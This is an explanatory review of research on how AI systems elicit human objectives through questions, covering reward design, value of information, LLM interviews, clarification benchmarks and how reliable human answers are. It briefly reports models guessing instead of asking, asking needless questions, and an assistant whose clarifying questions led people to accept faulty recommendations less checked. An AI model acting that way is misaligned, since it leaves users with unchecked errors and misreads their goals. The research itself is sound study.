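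The method has the same weakness as the catch-all. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may explain a person's action reasonably well with a wrong candidate and treat the remaining mismatch as a small human error. This becomes more likely as the list of candidates grows, because a long list usually contains something that fits. The only solution they see is to collect much more input from people, until no single candidate can explain all of it, and they call for research on how to ask for varied input. An AI could vary its questions by reserving some for subjects it hasn't yet asked about, even if it expects to learn little from them.

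### Active Inverse Reward Design

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) uses expected information gain to choose questions for the person who designs a reward function. In the paper's example, Alice is designing an agent that buys plane tickets. She wants cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid a red-eye (an overnight flight). She first gives price a weight of −1, and the agent picks a $6 flight. She would prefer a $7 flight without stops, so she adds a weight of −5 for each stop. The agent now picks the $7 flight, and Alice thinks she has finished. She has forgotten about red-eyes, because the agent never wrongly chose one while she was watching. On its next purchase, the agent buys a cheap red-eye that she doesn't want.

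In an earlier method, inverse reward design (2017), the agent treats Alice's reward function as evidence of what she wants, and assumes only that it leads to good behaviour on the flights she tested. The agent is therefore rightly unsure about red-eyes, but has no way to find out what she thinks of them. The active version lets it ask her. In each round, the agent shows Alice a few reward functions, chosen because it expects to learn the most from her answer. She looks at what the agent would do with each one and picks the best, and the agent updates its estimate of what she wants.

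In the example, the agent offers Alice two reward functions that ignore stops. One would lead it to buy the $6 flight, the other an $8 daytime flight. Alice prefers the $7 flight to both, but she picks the function that leads to the daytime flight. The agent learns that she dislikes red-eyes, which it could not have learned from her favourite flight alone.

The answer model is

P(Alice picks w) ∝ exp(β · true value of what the agent does with w)

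Here w is one of the reward functions on offer, and β again measures how reliably she picks the best. Suppose the two flights have the same number of stops and the agent measures value in dollars. If Alice would pay $3 to avoid a red-eye, the $8 flight is worth $1 more to her than the $6 one. With β at 0.5, the value Mindermann and colleagues used in their simulations, she picks the $8 flight 62 percent of the time. If she doesn't mind red-eyes, the $8 flight is worth $2 less to her than the $6 one, and she picks it 27 percent of the time. If she picks the $8 flight, an agent that started at 50 percent would become only 70 percent confident that she dislikes red-eyes, because the differences in value are so small.

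Checking every possible set of reward functions to find the best one takes too long. With 100 functions to choose from and five per question, there are about 75 million sets. The agent instead builds each set greedily. It starts with a random function, then keeps adding whichever one increases the expected gain most until the set is full, which takes about 500 calculations. In the experiments, the greedy method worked as well as picking the best of 10,000 random sets.

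Alice may find it hard to compare two reward functions that differ in many ways at once, so Mindermann and colleagues also designed feature queries, in which the agent fixes most of the weights and asks her to set the rest. She might move a slider for red-eyes, for example, and watch which flight the agent picks. The agent greedily chooses which weights to leave to her, and adjusts the fixed weights so that it learns as much as possible from her answer. Feature queries need more computation than a choice from a list, but they let Alice choose from many more reward functions with each answer. They worked well even when she could set only one weight at a time.

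Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on flight shopping and on a grid where an agent has to approach hot objects and avoid cold ones. They measured regret, which is how much worse the agent does in new environments than it would if it knew the true reward function. The agent learned more from the first answer when the simulated designer could choose from the full set of reward functions than when the designer chose from a small set. But small sets did better after as few as five questions. With the full set, the designer keeps picking a function that produces the best behaviour in the training environment, so further answers soon teach the agent little. Small sets often leave out that behaviour, so the designer has to choose among inferior options, and the agent learns which of them is better.

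In another experiment, Mindermann and colleagues produced the missing-candidate failure by giving the agent only candidates that scored each feature separately, when the true reward function depended on combinations of features. The agent became confident and then did badly in new environments. When its candidates included combinations, it learned well, even though its questions still asked about features one at a time.

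All the designers in these experiments were simulated, and they made mistakes exactly as the agent's answer model assumed, with the same β. The experiments therefore can't show how well the method works with people, who may find some choices confusing or answer with a consistent bias. Mindermann and colleagues also assumed, unrealistically by their own account, that the simulated designers chose as accurately from large sets as from small ones.

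The agent can't learn anything about features that never appear in the training environment. If Alice's test flights include no red-eyes, every penalty for red-eyes leads to the same purchases, so she has no reason to prefer one penalty to another. Better questions about the same flights can't fix this. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) has the system propose new environments in which the current reward function might fail, and ask the designer for a reward function that works there. The paper tests this in a simplified driving simulation. For Alice, the system would invent a set of flights that includes red-eyes. It can only propose features it can already represent, so it would still miss any consideration absent from its description of flights.

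### Information and importance

An AI that maximises information gain may still ask trivial questions, because it values a bit of information about scenery as much as a bit about survival. It could therefore ask about wind and elevation long before it asks about brains, as Soares feared.

Suppose the AI is planning a town. It has no idea whether people prefer hills or valleys, so a reliable answer would give it 1 bit of information. It is also 99 percent sure that people's brains don't matter, perhaps because nothing in its data distinguishes people from lifelike dolls. A reliable answer about whether brains matter would give it only 0.08 bits on average, so it asks about hills first.

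Value of information measures how much an answer would improve the AI's decisions:

Value = average over answers of [best expected result after the answer] − best expected result without asking

If choosing the right elevation is worth 1 point and choosing the wrong one is worth nothing, the AI expects 0.5 points without asking and 1 point with a reliable answer, so the question is worth 0.5. Now suppose that filling the town with dolls gains 20 points if brains don't matter and loses 1,000 if they do. Without asking, the AI would build dolls, because it expects 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 9.8 points. With a reliable answer, it would build them only if brains didn't matter, and would expect 19.8. The question about brains is therefore worth 10 points, twenty times as much as the one about elevation.

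| Question | Expected information gain | Value of information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do people prefer hills or valleys? | 1 bit | 0.5 points |
| Do people's brains matter? | 0.08 bits | 10 points |

The AI can also use this measure to decide when to stop asking. A question has no value if no answer would change what the AI does. If the improvement from asking is too small to justify taking the person's time, the AI should act without asking. The measure doesn't determine how cautiously the AI should act on the uncertainty that remains.

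Value of information is harder to calculate than information gain, because the AI has to know which decisions it will face and how good each result would be under each candidate. A household robot that learns a person's preferences today may use them next year for decisions that nobody has thought of yet. The AI also has to put the candidates on a common scale. The 1,000-point loss above came from the candidate under which brains matter. If the AI had recorded that loss as 10 points, it would have put the question near the bottom of its list. An AI that gives zero probability to brains mattering would calculate that the question has zero value and never ask it.

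Soares suggested that an AI with a sufficiently good model of people might already have the information it needs to work out that they care more about brains than about breezes. He thought the difficulty would be designing the AI to use this information correctly. It is much more plausible now than it was in 2015 that an AI would have this information, since present-day language models learn from text in which people constantly discuss what matters to them.

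A compromise is to maximise information about the quantity that a decision depends on. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) describes a system that asks clinicians which of two sets of patient outcomes is better. The researchers care less about the clinicians' full preferences than about whether a treatment helps by their standards. The system therefore chooses the question expected to provide the most information about the treatment's effect, averaged over the patients of interest. This avoids questions about preferences that have no bearing on the treatment. However, the system judges questions only by how much information they provide, so it doesn't distinguish a harmless error about the effect from a disastrous one.

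### Questions for real people

Much current research on choosing questions concerns cases where information gain is hard to calculate. According to *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), information gain is the leading method for reward functions with few adjustable numbers. A neural network has so many that tracking their probabilities takes a lot of computation, so researchers more often train several networks and ask about the pair of options on which their predictions differ most. When the candidates are written in words or code, a language model can propose both candidates and questions. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) describes a method that samples a set of each, then asks the question that divides the candidates most evenly.

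*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses a problem with the prior. In its example, a person shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee. She keeps the mug away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to people. The robot may then form a false belief, with some confidence, about how close to people she wants the mug. Because of that confidence, it expects to learn little from questions about distance to people, and it has to use its early questions to correct the error.

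Their method uses earlier techniques to sort the features of the task into three groups, then changes the robot's prior for each:

- For features the person taught well, such as distance to the laptop, the robot keeps what it has learned.
- For features she neglected, such as distance to people, it discards what it has learned and treats every weight as equally plausible.
- For features that a language model judges irrelevant, such as distance to an apple, it assumes a weight close to zero.

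The robot then chooses questions by information gain as usual. Most of its uncertainty is now about the neglected features, so most of its questions are too. In simulations, after five questions, the robot scored on average 13 percent higher than one that used the ordinary prior. The largest improvement was 30.8 percent, after four questions, in a case where the person had neglected two features.

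The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask her to focus on it. In a study with 12 people, the corrected prior and these explanations each helped the robot learn, and combining them helped more. Participants found the questions easier with an explanation, but one wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. The simulations had a similar problem. When only one feature had been neglected, explanations helped at first, but the robot's performance later declined. The robot learned from the answers that the person cared about distance to people, but not how much that mattered to her compared with distance to the laptop.

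The study was also easier than real use because the researchers told the robot which features the person had neglected. A robot that sorts the features itself can make mistakes. If it wrongly classifies a feature as neglected, it discards good information. If the language model wrongly labels a feature irrelevant, the robot comes close to removing the true objective from its list.

A question can also be informative in theory but too difficult for a person to answer correctly. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues studied this problem in *Choose, Don't Label* (2026), using computer programs in place of objectives. In their example, a user wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. She edits one photo to show what she means, but many programs would produce the same result, including one that blurs everyone who isn't smiling and one that blurs everyone who isn't blonde. Earlier systems would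 ask her to edit another photo, possibly a crowded one. The new system, Socrates, describes an imaginary photo of her with a smiling person who isn't blonde and a blonde person who isn't smiling, then asks who should stay unblurred. Each candidate program implies one of the possible answers.

Socrates chooses questions with a simpler measure than information gain:

Score = 1 − (largest share of programs that any answer would leave) − penalty for complexity

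A question with four answers that divide the programs evenly scores 0.75 before the penalty, because even the least helpful answer eliminates three quarters of them. The penalty favours questions that are easy to understand. In a study with 18 computer science students, participants answered 88.5 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 64.1 percent when they had to supply the correct output for an example. When Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates on 157 tasks, it found the intended program in all of them, while the earlier systems found it in between 76 and 86 percent.

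That perfect score depended on two favourable conditions. First, the intended program was always on the list, so the test could not show how Socrates fails when it is missing. The sample question about the photo offers "none of the above", but Socrates has no catch-all candidate that could gain probability when the list is wrong. Second, the test answers came from a program that never made a mistake, whereas the students got 11.5 percent of their questions wrong. Socrates permanently discards every program that conflicts with an answer, so a single mistake can eliminate the right one. If mistakes are independent, a person with the students' error rate would make at least one in about 39 percent of four-question tasks.

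## Asking in plain language

To calculate which question is best, an AI needs a list of candidates and a list of possible answers, and for most subjects a programmer has to write at least one of them by hand. A language model needs neither list, because it can ask Miriam in ordinary words why she got her flu shot and use her reply even if she starts talking about her father. Since 2023, researchers have measured how much models learn from such conversations. The models learn a fair amount when the questions are close to the decisions they later have to predict, but very little when the questions are about the person in general.

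### Five minutes with GPT-4

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 interview people for five minutes and then predict their judgements. They call the method generative active task elicitation, or GATE, and they tried it with three kinds of question:

- Open questions, such as what hobbies the person enjoys and why.
- Yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person likes articles about health and wellness.
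- Example cases, in which GPT-4 invents an article and asks whether the person would read it.

Open questions come closest to asking about objectives, because people can give reasons in their answers. The yes-or-no questions are mostly about features, such as an article's topic, and each example case is a single decision.

Each of the 388 participants worked on one of three subjects:

| Subject | What GPT-4 tries to learn | Test cases |
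| --- | --- | --- |
| News | Which articles the person would read | 16 real articles |
| Morality | When the person thinks it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread | 28 situations |
| Email addresses | Which strings of text the person thinks are valid addresses | 54 strings |

After the interview, participants judged test cases they had not seen before. GPT-4 read the interview and estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each one. Its score was the probability it had given to the person's actual answer. For example, if it estimated an 80 percent chance that someone would read an article, it scored 0.8 when they said yes and 0.2 when they said no. Li and colleagues measured how much higher this score was than GPT-4's score without an interview. They repeated the calculation for every minute of the conversation, so a method that raised the score early did better than one that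 reached the same level only at the end.

Other participants spent up to five minutes writing a description of what they wanted, and GPT-4 made its predictions from that. For news, two more groups said which of a series of real articles they would read. Open questions did better than all of these methods for news and email addresses, and about as well as written descriptions for morality. GATE's advantage over the older methods was statistically significant only for news and email addresses. Li and colleagues claimed in their first version (2023) that GATE outperformed the older methods, but in the published version they claim that it matches or outperforms them.

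By the end of the five minutes, the differences between methods were often no longer significant, because GATE learned quickly and then levelled off. For email addresses, only the example cases were significantly better than no interview. Open questions could still beat written descriptions on this task because the descriptions made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than they were with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu.

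People generally found the interviews less mentally demanding than writing a description, especially when they only had to say yes or no or judge an example. Those who wrote descriptions also overestimated how complete their descriptions were. For news, they rated the completeness at 5.3 out of 7 before they saw the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. The business students who forgot half of their objectives also noticed the gaps only when someone showed them what was missing.

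Li and colleagues also checked whether talking to GPT-4 had changed people's preferences. Participants who had been interviewed gave much the same answers to the test cases as those who had written a description. Because this compares groups, it could miss individual changes that cancel out.

A model that asks whatever seems sensible next can get stuck on one topic. When Li and colleagues tried Mixtral, an open-weights model, one participant mentioned a love of post-apocalyptic fiction. Mixtral asked about emergency shelters, food storage and water purification for more than ten turns, until the participant asked to talk about running instead. It then asked about articles on how running could build resilience in post-apocalyptic scenarios. An AI that chose its questions by calculating expected information gain would probably have changed the subject sooner.

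### Leaving the probabilities to another program

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, gave the calculation to a separate program. Their system, OPEN, uses GPT-4 for the words and a Bayesian model, which keeps explicit probabilities, for everything else. For news articles it works as follows:

1. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance.
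2. The Bayesian model assigns each feature a range of possible weights, with wider ranges for the features that GPT-4 ranked higher.
3. The Bayesian model looks for the comparison with the highest expected information gain. Each option has two of the ten features, so there are 990 comparisons to consider.
4. GPT-4 puts the chosen comparison into words and writes an example article for each option.
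5. The person picks an option, and the Bayesian model updates the weights.

The answer model is the same as for Alice's ticket-buying agent, with β = 1. The value of an option is the sum of the weights of its features. Suppose a reader's weights are 1.5 for science, 0.5 for politics, and zero for travel and sport. An article about science and travel is worth 1.5 to her, and one about politics and sport is worth 0.5. Under the model, she has a 73 percent chance of picking the first article.

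Handa and colleagues tested several versions of the system, each with about 40 people. Participants answered questions about features for five minutes, then chose between real New York Times articles in 15 pairs that were not part of the interview. Both parts of the system were useful. The system learned less when GPT-4, rather than the Bayesian model, chose the comparisons, and predictions were worse when GPT-4 made them from the same answers. Participants were much worse at expressing their preferences when they had to interpret each comparison from a list of ones and zeros.

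When GPT-4 also made the predictions, its open questions did far better than comparisons. The complete OPEN system did better still, but it can't use open answers because its Bayesian model can only process a choice between two options. It is therefore hard to tell which kind of question is more informative in itself, since the result depends on how the AI uses the answer. Some people also disliked the open questions. One complained that the chatbot seemed to have "its own 'agenda'", and another that it kept repeating itself.

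To test directly what people can report about their own priorities, Handa and colleagues asked participants to rank the ten features by importance and used the rankings to predict their choices. The predictions were poor with both formulas they tried for turning ranks into weights, partly because a ranking leaves out how much more one feature matters than the next. OPEN's own predictions also got worse when the researchers reduced its weights to a ranking. A reader's truthful report that she cares most about science isn't enough to predict whether she would choose a science article over one that combines politics and sport.

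OPEN never adds to its ten features, so, like any method with a fixed list, it can miss what a reader cares about. Handa and colleagues suggest that a later version could look for new features when its uncertainty grows.

Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024), in *MAPLE*, let the language model supply the prior as well. Their main example is a route planner. A driver explains that she is taking her family to the countryside, wants a safe and scenic route and is in no hurry. The language model then has to turn this into weights for ten concepts, including safety, scenery and time. MAPLE asks it several times, with some randomness, and gets a slightly different set of weights each time. These sets are its first candidates. It then assigns a probability to any other set of weights w according to how close it is to them:

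P(w | words) ∝ exp(−β · average distance from w to the language model's sets)

The larger β is, the more MAPLE relies on the language model's interpretation. Next, it shows the driver pairs of routes and asks which she prefers. Her choices narrow the distribution:

P(w | choices, words) ∝ P(choices | w) · P(w | words)

MAPLE prioritizes pairs for which it can't predict the driver's choice. Such pairs are often hard for her too, so the language model uses her comments on earlier questions to predict which pairs she would find too difficult, and skips them. In the route experiment, this raised the share of questions the driver could answer from 43 to 58 percent. She can also explain a choice, for example by mentioning that her car is electric, and the language model takes the explanation into account.

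The driver therefore describes features in her own words and then judges single cases. Mahmud and colleagues tested the result on routes that had not come up in the questions, and ran the same kind of test with a simulated household robot. After five answers, the robot's best version predicted 92 percent of new choices, compared with 82 percent for a method that used only comparisons. But with GPT-4o-mini as the language model, the robot misread some instructions so badly that it behaved worse than it did without language.

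Mahmud and colleagues simulated the drivers and householders in these experiments with written templates and left studies with real people to future work. This matters most for their finding that the driver's opening description almost settled the relative weights and her later choices barely improved them. A simulated driver describes her priorities accurately because someone wrote the description for her, whereas the real readers in the OPEN study could not even rank theirs reliably. Li and colleagues compared simulated participants with real ones and found that the simulations predicted the results well for news and email addresses but not for morality.

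### An hour about the whole person

If a short conversation about news helps an AI predict what someone will read, a long one about their life might help it predict much more. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) tested this on 46 adults. A language model asked each person ten open questions about different areas of psychology, then three to five follow-ups based on their replies. The questions were high-level, and people answered by describing their values, their fears and how they cope with difficulties.

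Participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer. Most of the questions asked them to choose between courses of action. OpenAI's GPT-5 read the interviews and tried to predict the participants' answers.

| What the prediction used | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The whole interview | 40.0% |
| The ten main questions only | 39.5% |
| A summary of the interview | 38.8% |
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
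| The other participants' most common answer | 40.7% |

An hour of conversation made no measurable difference. The study was small, but large enough to rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points.

To find out why, Su and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, look for the cause of each wrong prediction on the multiple-choice questions. In 85 percent of cases, it found nothing in the interview that favoured the person's choice over the alternatives, so reading more carefully would not have helped GPT-5 much. In a second check, Claude saw only the interviews and the dilemmas. It found relevant evidence about half of the time, but that evidence favoured the person's actual choice in only 35 percent of those cases. Guessing the most common answer would have been right in 48 percent of them. No human checked Claude's labels, but a model from a different company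 came to similar conclusions.

The interviews did contain information about personality. When GPT-5 had two guesses at a participant's Myers-Briggs personality type, the follow-up questions raised its success rate from 33 to 54 percent. Su and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models used two-hour interviews to reproduce people's survey answers fairly well. An AI can apparently learn from an interview what attitudes someone holds without learning what they will do when two of those attitudes conflict. For example, someone may say she values both honesty and loyalty without saying what she would do if a friend asked her to lie.

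In the GATE study, GPT-4 was given a specific topic to ask about, bread. Su and colleagues' interviewer was at a large disadvantage because it asked about the person in general, so nothing directed it to the conflicts in the dilemmas. Some participants also answered four fixed questions that came closer to real decisions, including one about a rule they follow and a time they broke it. These questions worked no better than the follow-ups the model generated.

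### Whether models ask at all

In all of these studies the researchers told the model to ask questions. Without that instruction, models have often guessed. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models factual questions, many of them ambiguous, such as who played Annie, a role that different actresses took in three films. When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most of the models recognised well over half of the ambiguous ones. But when simply asked to answer, none requested clarification in more than about 5 percent of ambiguous cases. These were older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

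Newer models ask more questions, but they still miss many that they need to ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed three to five necessary pieces of information from each of 300 programming and database tasks. In one task, the model must find the number of "quick" pit stops without being told what counts as quick. The models could ask for help at any time, and another language model answered relevant questions.

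| Model | Gaps asked about, database tasks | Relevant questions, database tasks | Gaps asked about, programming tasks | Relevant questions, programming tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 55.3% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.6% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 completed 91 percent of the database tasks when it had all the information, but 39 percent when it had to ask for what was missing. The 39 percent was the best result of the four models, though models released since may do better. Trinh and colleagues also found that training can improve this skill. When they rewarded a smaller model for asking well, it improved at both kinds of task, even if they had trained it on only one.

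Many gaps become visible only once the work has started. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61 percent of the gaps when it could look at the database, but 11 percent when it had to ask its questions from the task description alone. An AI that interviews a person once at the beginning will probably miss a lot for the same reason.

Models can also ask too much, or about the wrong things. In *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with incomplete instructions, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38 percent of the trials in which it asked anything. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) is more relevant to learning objectives, because its models had to ask about a person's true goals in scenarios with a robot. Less than a fifth of the questions from one model, Qwen, were purely about those goals. In both studies a model played the person, and neither tested whether what the AI learned carried over to other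 decisions. The studies by Su and Cardie and by Trinh and colleagues involved questions about missing facts and requirements, so they measure whether a model notices that it should ask, which is only the first step towards learning an objective.

Even good questions can make people less careful about checking the recommendation that follows. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. For half of the people, the assistant first asked two questions about features, such as whether they would install the lock themselves. Its recommendation then matched their answers, but in two of three decisions it broke a requirement stated in the instructions, such as installation within a week. People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the recommendation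 and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged. They were most likely to miss a mistake in the part of the decision that a question had covered.

These participants also received recommendations that fitted their preferences better, so the study can't fully separate the effect of being asked from the effect of a more suitable answer. Either way, the AI loses information, because a person's corrections are evidence too. If it treats silence as agreement, it will become more confident in a mistake that nobody checked for.

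### How far a general answer reaches

These studies suggest that high-level questions reveal which considerations matter to someone but little about how that person trades them off. Open questions helped GPT-4 predict which articles people would read, where knowing that someone plays tennis helps a lot. They helped less with predicting people's views on the ethics of stealing bread, and an hour of them made no difference to predicting choices in the dilemmas, where most people care about everything at stake. Comparisons show how much weight a person gives each consideration. It is therefore sensible to ask an open question first and then compare cases, as MAPLE does, although nobody has yet shown that MAPLE works with real people.

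Su and colleagues recommend asking about short scenarios that resemble the decisions the AI will face. This is good advice for a news recommender, but nobody can write such scenarios for situations they didn't foresee.

None of the studies with real participants tested whether answers about objectives predict what people would do in such situations. Researchers could ask people who have just had a flu shot whether they did it for their health, and use the answers to predict what they would do about a gas leak or a scorpion. The predictions would have to be more accurate than those of an AI that doesn't ask and assumes that everyone wants to be healthy. For values that nearly everyone shares, it will be hard to improve on that kind of assumption. Asking can help more where people differ, but in those cases the hour-long interviews predicted no better than the most common answer.

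## What an answer is evidence of

Nearly everyone will say yes if asked whether they care about their health. An AI can treat that answer as defining the objective, so that health is what the person wants because they said so. Or it can treat the answer as evidence about the objective, since a yes is more likely under some candidate objectives than under others.

If answers define the objective, no answer can be wrong, and the AI cannot resolve the contradiction when a person says one thing on Monday and the opposite on Thursday. If the AI instead treats answers as evidence of the objective, it can weigh them against each other, but it needs an answer model to do so. Most of the answer models described so far treat people's mistakes as random, though many of those mistakes are not.

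### How much a yes is worth

Suppose Miriam's father lives alone and has started having falls. An AI helping to plan his care considers two candidate objectives equally likely: he cares most about staying healthy, or he cares most about staying independent. It asks whether his health is important to him, and he says yes. People tend to agree with goals that sound worthy, so suppose he would say yes 95 percent of the time if health comes first and 80 percent of the time if independence does.

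P(health first | yes) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.475 / 0.875 ≈ 54%

An AI that treated the yes as a definition would now be certain. A no would have been more informative because it would have lowered the probability to 20 percent, but the AI had only a one in eight chance of getting that answer.

Repeating the question hardly helps, because whatever made him agree the first time will probably make him agree again. An AI that treated ten yeses as independent would raise the probability to 85 percent without good reason. Asking about the other goal, independence, doesn't help either. If he says yes to both goals, and the same percentages apply in reverse, the AI is back at 50 percent.

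The AI could instead ask him to choose between his own flat and a care home where he would fall less often. Suppose he would choose the flat 20 percent of the time if he puts health first, and 75 percent of the time if he puts independence first.

| Question | Answer | Chance of this answer if health comes first | Chance if independence comes first | Probability of "health first" afterwards, starting from 50% | Expected information gain |
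| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is your health important to you? | Yes | 95% | 80% | 54% | 0.04 bits |
| Is your independence important to you? | Yes | 80% | 95% | 46% | 0.04 bits |
| Care home with fewer falls, or your own flat? | Flat | 20% | 75% | 21% | 0.23 bits |

The choice gives the AI about six times as much information as either of the other questions, because he can't agree with both options. If his daughter is in the room and hopes he will choose the care home, he may still choose it out of politeness. He may also choose the flat for its garden, which has little to do with independence.

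These percentages are invented, and an AI would have trouble finding the real ones. Measuring how often people agree with a goal they don't hold requires knowing who doesn't hold it. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about behaviour also applies to answers, since answering a question is a kind of behaviour. A man who cares about his health and a man who is just being agreeable can both say yes, and the answer alone doesn't show which of them gave it. Researchers can avoid this problem in the laboratory by giving people a goal and then asking about it.

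### One goal, three wordings

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, did this with a simple driving game. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a common way of training AI systems, people judge pieces of behaviour and a program looks for the reward function that best explains their judgements. The players first learned what everything in the game was worth. Each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the destination earns 50. They then compared short stretches of driving.

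Even a player who knows all the rules has to decide what makes one stretch better than another. The usual answer model assumes that people add up the points in each:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(points in A − points in B)

The logistic function turns a difference into a probability, as in OPEN's answer model. A difference of 1 gives 73 percent, for example, and 5 gives more than 99 percent. Another model uses regret, which here means the number of points a stretch throws away compared with the best possible driving:

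P(A preferred to B) = logistic(regret of B − regret of A)

Suppose the car starts ten moves from its destination. In stretch A, it drives three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin, scoring −2 points. In stretch B, it drives three moves towards the destination, scoring −3. A player who adds up the points will prefer A 73 percent of the time. But A leaves the car 13 moves from the destination and B leaves it 7 away, so A loses 5 points in the long run, and a player who thinks about regret will almost always prefer B. If an AI assumes that this player was adding up points, it will take her choice of B as a sign that she dislikes coins, since only the coin makes the totals differ.

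Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave three groups of nine people the same training and the same pairs, and changed only the question:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The question about immediate outcomes caused a small but statistically significant shift in people's answers towards adding up points. The question about decision-making shifted answers slightly towards regret, but not significantly. When the program assumed the answer model that matched the question, it learned a reward function that led to near-perfect driving more often with either of these questions than with the neutral one.

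A follow-up with ten people per group gave less predictable results. The researchers added tunnels that sent the car to a random place, so that a good decision could end badly. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", intending the question to make people think about where the car ended up. It had no significant effect of that kind, but it significantly shifted their answers towards regret, which is a different standard in this version of the game. The groups were small, so the exact effects may not replicate. But even though the players all had the same goal and the researchers had chosen their words carefully, the researchers could not reliably predict which standard a wording would lead people to use.

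### What people know about their own reasons

Outside a game, the AI may want to ask people why they chose something. The best-known evidence against trusting their explanations is a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In its most famous experiment, as *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes it, people judged four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position, and they explained their choice by nonexistent differences between the stockings.

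*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that their results may reflect what participants thought the researchers expected of them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who read the stocking experiment as a failure of introspection confuse the process of deciding with its causes. A shopper may know how she compared the stockings without knowing that their position influenced her.

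The strongest evidence for self-knowledge comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices and compared them with the reports. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, where 1 would be a perfect match, and 0.57 in a third study, about movies. When the researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, the average guess was 0.44.

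People might have worked out their weights from what they remembered choosing, as an outsider could from seeing the same choices. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed other participants all of one person's choices and paid them according to how accurately they reported that person's weights. These observers did clearly worse than the people who had made the choices. So people seem to know something about their own decisions that others don't learn from seeing their choices, which is encouraging for an AI that learns by asking.

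Participants knew less about the method they had used, such as whether they weighed everything or looked only at the most important attribute. Between 35 and 47 percent described it correctly, compared with 17 percent expected by chance. The conditions also favoured accurate answers, because the researchers told people to pay attention to how they chose, listed every attribute, and asked for the weights right after the choices. Around half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, though the correlations remained high without them.

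The two experiments contradict each other less than they seem to. In the study of homes, the list included everything the researchers varied, whereas nobody looking at stockings thinks of position as a reason. An AI can therefore put some trust in a report of how much size mattered compared with traffic, but should put much less in a claim that nothing else mattered. The form of the report matters too, since Handa and colleagues got poor predictions from rankings.

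### Opinions made on the spot

Sometimes people form a preference only when someone asks for one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews decades of research on this, including work by the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued that it happens often. People may choose A over B and then rate B higher. They respond differently to a 90 percent survival rate than to a 10 percent death rate, and the order of the options affects what they choose. When political scientists asked people the same questions months apart, answers on several issues were close to random.

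Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such answers in two collections of human ratings gathered for AI research. In one of them, PRISM, some people had unknowingly rated the same exchange more than once. One person rated an AI's reply to "Hello", a greeting and an offer of help, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54.

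The researchers treat these as different problems. A greeting gives people almost nothing to have a preference about, so they call the ratings a non-attitude and would discard them. The reply about West could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the person was thinking about. They call this a constructed preference and would still use it, with caution, because it contains some information about what the person cares about. They also identify simple mistakes, such as not reading the reply, and genuine preferences, which are stable over time and across wordings, predict what people do and fit with their other attitudes.

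Of 44 repeated ratings that differed by at least 15 points, 57 percent were classified as non-attitudes and 32 percent as constructed preferences. Only inconsistent ratings were included, so these figures don't show that most ratings are meaningless. The second collection, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of how common inconsistency is. When people rated the harmfulness of two requests that meant the same thing, 71 percent of the pairs of scores were within 15 points of each other and 17 percent were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing. Only three pairs of requests were equivalent, so the percentages could easily differ for other subjects.

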